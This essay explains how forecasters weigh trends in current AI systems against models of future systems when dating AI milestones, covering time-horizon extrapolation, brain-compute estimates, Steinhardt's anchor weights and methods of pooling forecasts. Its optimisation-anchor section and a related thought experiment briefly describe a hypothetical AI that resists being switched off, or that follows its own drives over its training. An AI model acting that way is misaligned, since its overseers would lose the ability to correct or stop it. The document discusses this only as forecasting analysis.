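# How much weight to give current AI systems and models of future systems when forecasting AI progress

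## What are the two kinds of evidence about future AI?

Forecasters use two main kinds of evidence to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability and what AI systems will be like when it does. The first is how good existing systems are and how fast they have been improving. The second is reasoning about the future system itself, such as how much computing power it would need or how something far more capable than today's systems would behave. The two often point to different dates, so forecasters must decide how much weight to give each.

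### Timelines and milestones

People in the field call this sort of forecast a *timeline*. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated capability. For each year, it gives the probability that AI will have reached that capability by then. The *median* is the date at which that probability reaches 50%. The *tails* are the very early and very late dates that the forecaster thinks are unlikely but possible. Forecasters often report them as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

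Medians get most of the attention, but forecasts with similar medians can differ widely in their later dates. In a review of timelines by the research group Epoch AI, two forecasts from 2022 have medians of 2039 (from the forecasting site Metaculus) and 2040 (from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on AI timelines). Their 90th percentiles are 2193 and 2077, so the Metaculus forecast leaves a one-in-ten chance that the AI it predicts will arrive after 2193. Epoch AI filled in some percentiles in the review by fitting a curve.

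The forecasts were also of slightly different events, and a date means little until the forecaster has defined the event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation also requires the economy to put the machines to work. Even within a single definition, the framing of the question can move the answer by ten to 15 years. Agreeing on a definition doesn't end the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

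Some recent forecasts use more precisely defined milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They all think it will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. They separately give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

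### Extending a trend

*Extrapolation from current systems* means forecasting by extending measured trends in existing AI. A much-used example comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale called the *time horizon* to compare weak models from 2019 with strong ones from 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. This length is a measure of the task's difficulty. When an AI succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

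Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning, ranging from one second of human work to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and ran each AI model about eight times per task. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and for each model the researchers fitted a curve to the fall:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives β, which sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. The logarithm of h, plotted against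 the models' release dates, lies close to a straight line, so h doubled at a roughly steady rate, once every 207 days, or about seven months.

One can forecast by extending the line. For example, a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about 91 times o3's horizon, which is six and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, AI systems would reach it 3.7 years after o3's release in April 2025, around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues, extrapolating from the whole trend and allowing for error, gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

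Their seven-month growth rate now looks too slow. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that a model released in February 2026 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with wide error bars. Extrapolating from o3 at the seven-month rate would have given about five hours.

### Reasoning from the system to come

A forecaster using a *model of a future system* starts from what a more capable system would be like or would require, rather than from what current systems can do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, draws the same distinction between two methods and prefers this one for tasks that present systems can't do at all, where there is no useful trend to extend.

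The usual starting point is the human brain, because it shows that a physical object of modest size can do whatever people do. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. A person has lived for roughly a billion (10^9) seconds by age 30, so the brain performs about 10^24 operations while that person grows up and learns a trade. This is an estimate of how much computation would be enough to train a machine to human level, if the machine had a similar amount of experience and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

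The argument depends heavily on its proviso about the algorithm. Erdil reports that the largest training runs passed 10^24 operations around 2023 without producing a machine with general human ability, and concludes that AI algorithms were still worse than the brain's in many domains. A skeptic of the method might instead conclude that the brain's computing power was never a good guide to how much such a machine needs.

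A quite different model of the future system is the perfect optimiser. The forecaster ignores how engineers build AI and asks what an agent would do if it always took the action that best served its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is an AI with the goal of making paperclips, which turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. The same assumption implies that such an agent would generally resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because it could achieve nothing once off. This argument uses no measurements and leaves out nearly everything researchers have learned about how neural networks train and generalise. Its predictions about behaviour hold provided that the real system comes close enough to the ideal.

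Current systems, the brain and the perfect optimiser are all *anchors*. An anchor is a reference class (a set of cases the forecaster treats as similar to the one in question) or a starting estimate for a forecast. The word does not imply bias here, unlike "anchoring" in psychology.

### What each kind borrows from the other

In practice the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate. The time-horizon line runs up through a day, a week and a year, but nothing on the graph marks the point at which an AI could replace a programmer. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly in software, they are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's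 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks that called for judgement than at coding. So a forecaster who wants a date for some milestone has to decide which horizon, on which tasks, would be enough, and that decision depends on what they expect the future system to be like and what work it will do.

The choice of threshold greatly affects the forecast date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to four thresholds: a working day of 8 hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000. The highest is 250 times the lowest, or about eight doublings. At seven months per doubling, the trend reaches the highest threshold about four and a half years after the lowest. At four months per doubling, the gap is a little under three years.

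Cotra gives a reason to doubt that the highest threshold means much. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they can share a month-long project, and they nearly always share one that takes years of work. If long projects are bundles of shorter ones, AI agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks might keep projects of any size moving, with some agents assigning work to others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task that requires understanding the whole. But a forecaster who thought it would work completely would set the threshold at 80 hours instead of 2,000. With the same data and the same seven-month rate, they would expect the milestone more than two and a half years sooner.

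A forecaster's picture of the end state can also change the shape of the trend line. A system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. A forecaster who expects such a system therefore has a reason to bend the curve upwards. The early data did not support doing so. METR tried fitting a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, to models released up to March 2025, and the plain exponential fitted much better. Whether to bend the curve anyway depends on what the forecaster expects of future systems, so a forecast that looks like an extrapolation also includes that judgment.

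Forecasts based on models of future systems also rely on evidence from current ones, because estimating what human-level AI requires doesn't establish when it will arrive. Erdil recounts that in 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at around 10^16 operations per second. To predict human-level AI in 2029 from that estimate, Kurzweil had to extrapolate from current hardware using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

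Erdil's own calculation has the same structure. It estimates how much computation people must use before they find algorithms that match the brain's. Erdil takes 10^45 operations as an upper limit, from a physical bound on how much useful computation evolution could have done, and guesses that people have used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far. Erdil treats each factor of ten in between as equally likely to be the one where the search succeeds. If cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 or so factors of ten, which gives about a 20% chance of success by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for the model being wrong, but then argues that the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The calculation combines a theory about brains and evolution, which gives the limit of 10^45,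 with a guess about where present spending and hardware are heading, which gives the thousandfold growth.

The model of a perfect optimiser doesn't even provide a requirement from which to start a forecast. To estimate when AI systems will behave like perfect optimisers, forecasters have to look at how persistently current systems pursue goals and how fast that is changing.

In the simplest cases, the time-horizon forecast and the brain-based forecast reduce to one piece of arithmetic:

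date = today + doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

Forecasters who extend a trend measure the present level and the doubling time carefully, but often guess the required level. Those who reason from the brain work hard to estimate the required level, and take the present level and the doubling time from the industry's record. With either method, a tenfold error in the required level shifts the forecast by 3.3 doublings.

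### Three meanings of "weight"

Forecasters don't all mean the same thing by the *weight* they give a method. Some mean the probability that the method is right. For its review, Epoch AI asked each staff member how likely it was that a model's assumptions and methodology were "essentially accurate". One person's answers for different models need not add up to 100%. Someone might give a brain-based model a 30% chance of being right and a trend-based model 10%, and think it 60% likely that both are wrong.

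Weight can also mean a share in an average, and shares must add up to one. If the same person averaged the two forecasts, the 30% and 10% would become shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the 60% chance that both are wrong would be left out. Epoch AI made this conversion by rescaling the staff's answers, which it then averaged. A model based on the brain and evolution got a share of 0.50, one based mainly on how long researchers have tried without success got 0.28, and three others split the rest. Epoch AI rightly cautions against reading these numbers as exact credences, since rescaling turned probabilities into shares of an average.

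Weight can also mean how much attention to give something. An unlikely hypothesis may deserve a month of thought if it would be disastrous when true, while a trend that supplies most of a forecast may take only five minutes to extrapolate. *anchor weights for ml*, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, is partly about weight in this sense. Steinhardt gives each anchor a number for how far to rely on it in reasoning about future systems, says that the right number depends on the question, and wants "serious consideration" for the hypotheses that the leading anchors generate. One can convert these numbers into shares in an average of dates, but that is not what they represent.

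From here on, *weight* means the share of credence a forecaster gives to one source of evidence, except where Epoch AI's staff ratings or Steinhardt's numbers are discussed in their original sense. The weights add up to one, and the forecast produced by averaging with them is a *mixture*. If extrapolation has a weight of 0.6, the trend-based timeline supplies six-tenths of the average. This does not mean that six-tenths of the forecast rests on measurements of present systems, because the threshold used in that timeline came from somebody's picture of a future system.

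## What weights did Jacob Steinhardt propose?

Steinhardt published his weights in early 2022, in a series of blog posts about future machine-learning (ML) systems and their risks. The introduction to the series, *More Is Different for AI*, divides people who think about these risks into two camps. The Engineering camp reasons from experience with existing systems, and the Philosophy camp reasons from thought experiments about much more capable ones. Committed members of each camp tend to think the other's work is confused or irrelevant. Steinhardt leaned towards Engineering at first, and he puts the typical ML researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at roughly 0%. He came to think that most ML researchers greatly underrate Philosophy, that the Philosophy camp underrates data, and that there was no single good approach.

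Steinhardt argues that successful forecasters usually average over many worldviews and reference classes. He therefore recommends that people predicting what future AI will be like do the same, and give more weight to the anchors that better match what they want to predict.

### The three anchors

Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, begins with the *current ML anchor*, which means expecting future systems to resemble present ones. He calls it a pretty good starting point. Its weakness is that models gain abilities nobody designed just from being made larger, and a forecaster who extends existing trends won't predict those abilities.

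A forecaster using the *human anchor* looks for things that people do well and current systems do badly, and expects later systems to do them well too. In 2022, an obvious example was completing a project that takes several months. This gives a list of abilities to expect but, as Steinhardt notes, no indication of how quickly they will appear. He also worries that comparisons with people are very persuasive even though their track record is "mixed at best". He guesses that people give this anchor too much weight unless they make an effort to consider other anchors, because intuitions about human behaviour already shape how they think about any intelligent agent.

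Some of his readers disagreed. One argued that a thinking machine belongs to a class containing humans and almost nothing else, and that people who expected AI to resemble the brain had correctly predicted both the success of neural networks and their need for long training. Another reader replied with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network badly misidentify them. Someone challenged this apparently deep difference between networks and brains by citing an experiment in which people did better than chance at classifying adversarial images that looked like noise.

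The *optimisation anchor* is the perfect optimiser described earlier. Steinhardt values it because its predictions differ from those of the other two anchors, which gives anyone who finds both incomplete an independent view. But neural networks often generalise in natural ways, researchers can examine how they represent things internally, and their behaviour changes smoothly during training. He thinks people who rely on the optimisation anchor underemphasise these facts and are too pessimistic as a result.

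Steinhardt treats thought experiments in general, including the perfect optimiser, as a way to generate new anchors. In one that he particularly likes, an agent works for long periods and does most of its learning from the text in front of it, which researchers call in-context learning. Developers train a network by gradient descent, which slowly adjusts the numbers inside it, whereas in-context learning leaves those numbers unchanged. The agent's behaviour might then depend less on how its developers had trained it and more on whatever drives it happened to have, such as a drive to gather information. The change could also be sudden, because in-context learning is fast.

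Steinhardt thinks thought experiments are good for identifying problems like this but bad for getting the details right. Early ones involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time, whereas he expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. In more recent ones, an AI has distinct "goals" and "objectives", and he doubts that these ideas map cleanly onto real systems.

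### The nine weights

In *anchor weights for ml*, Steinhardt replaces the optimisation anchor with thought experiments as a whole, adds six more anchors and gives each a number. The numbers add up to 10.7, so each anchor's share of the total weight is its number divided by 10.7.

| Anchor | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Current ML | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
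| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 2% |
| Biological systems | 0.2 | 2% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 1% |

The top three anchors account for 84% of the weight. Steinhardt says the one that most sets him apart is complex systems, meaning systems made of many interacting parts, such as brains, organisations, economies and ecosystems. The idea of emergence comes from the study of these systems, and he thinks most people overlook them despite their relevance to ML.

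Steinhardt gives humans a weight of only 3%, although they are the only known example of general intelligence. He gives more weight to broad reference classes than to single examples, because a pattern that holds across many different cases is more likely to hold in a new one. In his comments on the online forum LessWrong, collected in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, he describes humans as "a reference class with a single data point". There are billions of people, but they all have the same kind of brain. He makes one exception for non-human animals, which get a very low weight even though they are a broad class, partly because they are hard to study and partly because he expects future systems to be more capable than humans.

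He doesn't apply the rule consistently, though. Corporations and biological systems also look like broad classes, yet he gives each less weight than humans. One could defend the lower weight for corporations by counting them all as a single example, as variations on one human institution, but then the number of examples depends on how finely the forecaster divides the cases, and the rule no longer determines the weights.

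The anchors also overlap. Steinhardt describes complex systems as including brains, organisations, economies and biological systems, so several of the small anchors add weight to one that already has 28%. Complex systems and the six small anchors together have 4.7 points, or 44%, which is more than current ML has, even though current ML is at the top of the table.

The overlap affects how the nine weights divide between the two kinds of evidence in the previous section. If everything except current ML counts as a model of a future system, current systems get 37% and models of future systems get 63%. If the comparison includes only current ML and thought experiments, current systems get 67%. Which kind of evidence gets more weight therefore depends on how one classifies complex systems.

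### Limits on the ratio

Steinhardt's strongest claim is about how to weight current ML against thought experiments. He gives current ML twice as much weight, and says the reverse would also be defensible. But he thinks many people implicitly use a ratio of about 5:1 or more in one direction or the other, which he doesn't consider defensible.

This claim implies a minimum weight. If a forecaster uses only two sources, a 2:1 ratio gives the less favoured one a third of the weight, and a 5:1 ratio gives it a sixth, or about 17%. If 5:1 is already too extreme, each source must get more than a sixth. Steinhardt doesn't say whether 3:1 or 4:1 is acceptable, so it's unclear whether a share between a sixth and a third is enough.

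The minimum weight for current ML is lower when all nine anchors are used. Current ML and thought experiments together have six of the 10.7 points, and one sixth of those six is one point, or about 9% of the total. Someone who kept Steinhardt's other weights could therefore give current ML just over 9% without breaking his rule. The rule doesn't require at least a sixth of all credence to go to current systems.

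Steinhardt had given different limits shortly before, in reply to a reader of an earlier post in the series. The reader had pointed out that all of his evidence came from engineering, and had asked whether the philosophical approach had ever made better predictions on any relevant measure. Steinhardt replied that the default view in ML was 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and recommended something closer to 50–50. He described himself as 70–30 "since I love data", thought 30–70 was also reasonable, and ruled out only 95–5 and 5–95. The 70–30 split is close to his later 2:1, but 95–5 is 19:1, far beyond his later limit of 5:1. An 85–15 split would break the later rule, but his earlier comment doesn't cover it. The exact minimum of one sixth is therefore much less secure than the general view that both sources deserve substantial weight.

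Steinhardt's arguments don't produce a number either. He argues against 5:1 on the grounds that current ML often misses important developments and that thought experiments sometimes catch them. His objection to 1:5 is that empirical findings often carry over to more capable systems. If he is right on both counts, neither source should get a weight of zero. To justify a weight of one sixth, he would need to know how often each source is right when the two disagree, and he doesn't estimate this.

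Steinhardt gives one figure for how seriously to take an idea. If one of the top three anchors suggests a hypothesis and he can't strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the other two will eventually support it. For instance, suppose someone spends an hour looking for a reason why in-context learning could never come to dominate an agent's behaviour and finds no strong one. By his estimate, there is at least a 30% chance that experiments and the study of complex systems will eventually support the idea that it could.

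This rule helps forecasters avoid dismissing ideas just because they sound strange, but it depends heavily on how hard they try during that hour. Suppose four rival hypotheses survive and at most one can ever win the support of the other anchors. Giving each a 30% chance would add up to 120%, so the forecaster should have ruled out at least one. The 30% is also the chance that a hypothesis will gain support later, not the chance that it is true. Someone could test the figure by listing the surviving hypotheses and counting, some years later, how many had gained that support. Steinhardt presents it as his own judgement and doesn't report such a count.

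### From what systems will be like to when they arrive

Steinhardt weighted evidence about what future systems will be like. To forecast a date, a forecaster also needs to define a milestone and use each anchor to estimate when AI will reach it. They also need to reassess how much to trust each anchor, because one that predicts behaviour well may predict dates badly.

Some anchors can be used to estimate a timeline. Current ML has measured trends, such as METR's time horizon, and there are estimates of computation for humans and evolution, such as Erdil's. Complex systems and thought experiments, which together get 47% of Steinhardt's weight, are much harder to use in this way. For example, the thought experiment about in-context learning describes a change that Steinhardt considers likely to happen eventually, and possibly suddenly, but it doesn't suggest a year.

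If a forecaster leaves out the anchors that don't provide dates, the remaining weights are 4 for current ML, 0.3 for humans and 0.5 for evolution. Current ML then has five sixths of the total weight, a ratio of 5:1 to the two anchors behind the computation estimates. Steinhardt's objection to 5:1 was about thought experiments, so this result doesn't strictly contradict him. But a forecaster who started from his weights to avoid relying too much on present trends would end up relying mostly on them.

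The alternative is to build a timeline for every anchor. For the complex systems anchor, the forecaster might study how often such systems change abruptly and widen the range of dates around the trend accordingly. This would preserve the weights, but nearly half of the forecast would then come from timelines the forecaster had largely made up.

The appropriate weights depend on the question being forecast, as a comparison with the Epoch AI ratings in the previous section shows. A model based on the brain and evolution got a 50% share in those ratings, while humans and evolution together get about 7% in Steinhardt's list. The shares aren't strictly comparable because the two lists contain different alternatives. But the gap also makes sense because the brain may be a poor guide to how a neural network will behave and still be one of the few available guides to how much computation a machine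 needs to match a person.

Later in 2022, Steinhardt considered dates himself, using a reference class that isn't among the nine. In his comments, he recommended relying more on the general pace of technological progress and less on detailed theories about AI, since those had mostly turned out wrong. From what he called a very sketchy set of data on how long people had taken to solve major technical challenges, he got a median of about 35 years for human-level AI, or around 2057. He then used current ML to adjust this historical estimate, saying that one should probably shorten it because ML was progressing quickly.

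### Do weights mean anything without a question?

Steinhardt asked readers to post their own weights. One replied that they found this hard without a more specific question, because future systems will probably resemble each anchor on the list, including humans, in some respects and differ from it in others. The reader also thought the exercise might do harm. Someone who has just rated how pro-Israel they are on a scale of one to ten may become worse at answering factual questions about Israel, because they start defending a position. A forecaster who has declared a weight of four for current ML might similarly start defending that weight.

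Steinhardt agreed that discussing concrete disagreements is better, but said that some people would strongly reject his list even in the abstract, for example because they put almost no weight on current ML. Such differences often go unstated, and he saw a list of numbers as a quick way to reveal them.

This is a good defence of the numbers as a way to start an argument, but it weakens the claim that 5:1 is never defensible. The trend deserves nearly all the weight in a forecast of the time horizon METR will measure for a model released next month, and a forecaster who gave a third of the weight to thought experiments would do worse. There is little relevant data on how an AI far more capable than its operators would respond to an attempt to switch it off, so a ratio well below 1:1 seems reasonable for that question. The floor is most plausible for questions between these extremes, where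 the systems are different enough from today's for trends to mislead but similar enough for experiments to be informative.

Steinhardt also invited anyone who disagreed to write up a case for extreme weights in either direction. Nobody did so in the discussion under his post, which contains only the objection about unspecified questions and his answer. The reader who had earlier asked for evidence that philosophy leads to better predictions came closest to defending a very high weight on data, but did not argue for any particular ratio. In a later essay, Erdil leans toward giving data less weight, but mainly for tasks that present systems cannot do.

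## How does a weight change a timeline?

Forecasters who have two timelines and a weight can combine them by averaging the probabilities for each date:

P(t) = w·E(t) + (1 − w)·M(t)

E(t) is the probability that AI reaches the milestone by date t if the forecaster extrapolates from current systems. M(t) is the corresponding probability from a model of a future system. P(t) is the average of the two, weighted by w, a number between zero and one. Statisticians call this linear pooling, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces it back at least to 1961. The method extends to any number of sources.

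### A worked example

The figures for E and M in this table are invented. M doesn't reach 50% until 2040.

| Reached by | E | M | Mixture, 2:1 for E | Mixture, 2:1 for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 50% | 15% | 38% | 27% |
| 2032 | 80% | 30% | 63% | 47% |
| 2036 | 90% | 40% | 73% | 57% |

With straight lines between the points, the mixture that favours E passes 50% in about 2030.4, and the one that favours M in about 2033.3. Averaging the two medians, 2029 and 2040, with the same weights instead gives 2032.7 and 2036.3, which are two to three years later than the medians of the mixtures.

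The results differ because the mixture averages probabilities at a fixed date, while the shortcut averages dates at a fixed probability. The shortcut therefore ignores how steep each curve is. When E has twice the weight, the mixture reaches 50% once E is half as far above 50% as M is below it. This happens in 2030.4, when E is at 64% and M is at 22%. E is gaining ten percentage points a year then, so it reaches 64% less than a year and a half after its median.

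Suppose M doesn't reach 50% until 2100, but its figures up to 2036 stay the same. Neither mixture's median changes, because both fall before 2036, but the 2:1 average of the medians rises from 2032.7 to 2052.7.

### When the weight matters

If a forecaster raises w by an amount d, the probability for any date changes by d times the gap between the sources:

change in P(t) = d · (E(t) − M(t))

Going from 2:1 for M to 2:1 for E raises w from 1/3 to 2/3. The sources' probabilities differ by 35 percentage points for 2029 and 50 for 2032, so the mixture's probabilities for those years rise by about 12 and 17 points. If both sources gave a 5% chance by 2027, the mixture would give 5% whatever the weight. Forecasters who argue about weights should therefore check whether their sources differ on the years they care about.

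The effect on the median also depends on how steeply the mixture is rising there. Taking five percentage points of weight away from E delays the median by about three months if E started with two thirds of the weight, but by a year if it started with one third. In the second case, both curves have flattened by the median, so a small loss of probability takes longer to make up.

The late tail comes mostly from M, which has the wider distribution. The mixture that favours E gives a 27% chance that the milestone comes after 2036. E contributes 7 percentage points of this and M contributes 20, so M accounts for about three quarters of the tail although it has only one third of the weight. For the same reason, a forecaster who reaches 2036 without seeing the milestone should then trust M more. E's 90th percentile is 2036, but the mixture's is some time after 2040. Even if E's cumulative probability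 rose to 100%, the mixture could not reach 90% until M's reached 70%.

Real forecasts can have extremely long tails. In Epoch AI's review, the model with half the weight, based on the brain and evolution, has a median of 2052, but the weighted average of all five models has a median of 2089 and a 90th percentile of 3022. Two of the other models, one based on how long researchers have tried without success and one on past changes in economic growth, each give only about a 20% chance by 2100. Together they have 44% of the weight but, using the review's rounded figures, account for about 70% of the probability after 2100.

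*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same effect in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The average of their probabilities for full automation of labour reaches 50% in 2110 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Most of the researchers' curves are close to 100% by 2500, but a minority are much lower and keep the average down.

### Other ways to combine two timelines

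*Logarithmic pooling* multiplies the sources instead of adding them. If e(t) and m(t) are the probability densities, meaning the probability per year around date t, the pooled density is proportional to

e(t)^w · m(t)^(1 − w)

and the forecaster rescales it so that the total probability is one. *Quantile averaging* takes each probability level in turn and averages the dates at which the sources reach it. Averaging the medians, as in the shortcut above, is quantile averaging for the 50% level alone.

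The choice of weight matters most when the sources conflict. For example, two equally weighted sources might give bell curves, one centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of two years and the other centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of four years.

| Rule | Chance by 2035 | Chance from 2035 to 2040 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 50% | 5% | Two humps, at 2030 and 2045 |
| Logarithmic pool | 79% | 21% | One hump, at 2033 |
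| Quantile average | 20% | 60% | One hump, at 2037.5 |

The mixture preserves the disagreement between the sources. Quantile averaging gives most of the probability to the late 2030s, to which both sources give little probability. The logarithmic pool favours dates that neither source rules out, and it is closer to the narrower source. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the mixture to a logical "OR" and the logarithmic pool to an "AND". If either source gives a date zero probability, so does the logarithmic pool. The paper also proves that, whatever the outcome, the mixture and the logarithmic pool with equal weights each give it a log density at least as high as the average of the sources' log densities.

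For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster puts an event at 10% and the other at 1%. The mixture gives 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the mixture hardly changes, at 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the second forecaster has good reason to be so confident, but a serious weakness if they are overconfident.

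A timeline covers many yes-or-no questions, and pooling the odds on one of them can give a different answer from pooling the whole timeline. In the bell-curve example, the logarithmic pool of the two densities gives a 79% chance by 2035, while pooling the odds on the single question "by 2035?" gives 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on LessWrong, uses a similar inconsistency to argue for the mixture. In its example, three experts forecast three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Pooling the odds for each outcome separately gives 32.5% three times, which adds up to only 97.5%. Rescaling the numbers fixes this, but then the probability of an outcome depends on which other questions the experts answered. A mixture gives the same answer however one divides up the question.

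### Which rule to use

The right rule for combining sources depends on how they relate to each other. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the mixture is correct when the sources describe alternatives and only one of them applies. In their example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Epoch AI used this reasoning to average its model-based timelines, since each model starts from different assumptions and its weight can represent the probability that those assumptions hold.

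Averaging is too cautious when the sources have independent evidence about the same thing. If two well-calibrated forecasters both started at 50% and each reached 80% from separate evidence, their forecasts together justify 94%, because multiplying their odds of 4:1 and 4:1 gives 16:1. Tammet and colleagues simulated gamblers who bet on pooled forecasts for 100 rounds. With independent evidence, a gambler who averaged ended with about 1/478 as much money as one who multiplied the odds. With an ambiguous question like the one about Cambridge, a gambler who averaged ended with about 64 times their starting money, while one who multiplied the odds lost more than four fifths of theirs.

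Logarithmic pooling makes most sense when each person has already considered all the evidence, particularly if they considered mostly the same evidence. Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds for its judgement-based forecasts and got a median of 2045. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically beats averaging on real-world data. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) argues that averaging can be justified as a procedure for a group but not as a way to combine evidence. The Cambridge case seems to be a good counterexample, as long as the sources really are alternatives.

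Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that quantile averaging suits sources that are noisy estimates of the same distribution. It would suit several analysts who fit the same METR trend to slightly different sets of models, for example, because their dates would differ mostly because of noise. Quantile averaging works badly on surveys with extreme answers. Adamczewski found that the median researcher gave full automation a 50% chance within 70 years, while the mean answer was about 784,000 years.

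Another flaw of mixtures is that they are too spread out when their sources are well calibrated but disagree. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a version of this result, and *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* uses quantile averaging partly for this reason. But quantile averages can be too narrow. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) analysed 49 studies of expert judgement, and in 28 of them the quantile average failed a standard test of statistical accuracy.

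Weather forecasters can check their calibration every day, but nobody has a long record of correctly dating human-level AI. Howerton and colleagues point out that the extra width of a mixture can improve the forecast if the sources are overconfident and far apart. An extrapolation and a model of a future system usually differ on something substantive, such as whether present methods will be enough, and averaging their dates would hide that difference. The mixture is therefore the best default for combining E and M, although it is only approximately right, since each usually includes assumptions taken from the other.

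### Double counting

Those borrowed assumptions make agreement between sources weaker evidence than it looks. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) illustrates this with two people judging whether a coin has two heads. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be two-headed or fair, and each person sees one flip land heads. Each should then put the probability that it is two-headed at two thirds. If they saw the same flip, their combined forecast should still be two thirds, but if they saw different flips, it should be four fifths. Nobody can tell from the two individual forecasts alone which of these is right.

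For AI timelines, the shared source of error is often a forecast of computing power. Suppose E requires six more doublings of effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) and M requires ten. If both assume one doubling a year, they predict waits of six and ten years. If doublings really take two years, their forecasts should be 12 and 20 years. No weight can fix this, because any weighted average of the original forecasts is between six and ten years. If E and M had predicted the same date, a forecaster might have taken the agreement as confirmation, even though both were wrong for the same reason.

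Adding sources doesn't help if they use the same forecast of computing power. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on combining judgements, notes that the bias from shared information does not shrink as the crowd grows. However, *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that a weighted average can give shared information the right weight and still give too little to what each forecaster alone knows. For example, the average of the two coin forecasts is two thirds, which is correct for one flip but too low for two.

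Counting the same method more than once under different names can also distort the weights. In Epoch AI's review, Cotra's brain-and-evolution model has a weight of 0.50 among the models, and Cotra's personal forecast has a weight of 0.17 among the judgements. The personal forecast comes from an updated version of the same model. Epoch AI keeps the two lists separate, but averaging them equally would put about a third of the total weight on one method. The true share would probably be larger, because other forecasters may have used the model for their own judgements.

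The best remedy is to take the shared input out of both sources and forecast it separately. A forecaster can set out a few scenarios for computing power, work out E and M within each, mix them, and then average the results, weighted by each scenario's probability. This doesn't improve the forecast of computing power, but it shows how much the timeline depends on it.

### Neither source is right

A mixture of two sources always lies between them. In the worked example, the probability for 2029 stays between 15% and 50% whatever the weight. That limit is reasonable only if one of the sources is roughly right. Both could be wrong if they share a bad input, if AI speeds up its own development more than either allows for, or if governments stop the largest training runs. Rescaling the sources' chances of being right so that they add up to one leaves out the possibility that both are wrong.

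One can instead give it a probability, u, and add a third distribution N(t), for what to expect if neither source is right:

P(t) = (1 − u)·[w·E(t) + (1 − w)·M(t)] + u·N(t)

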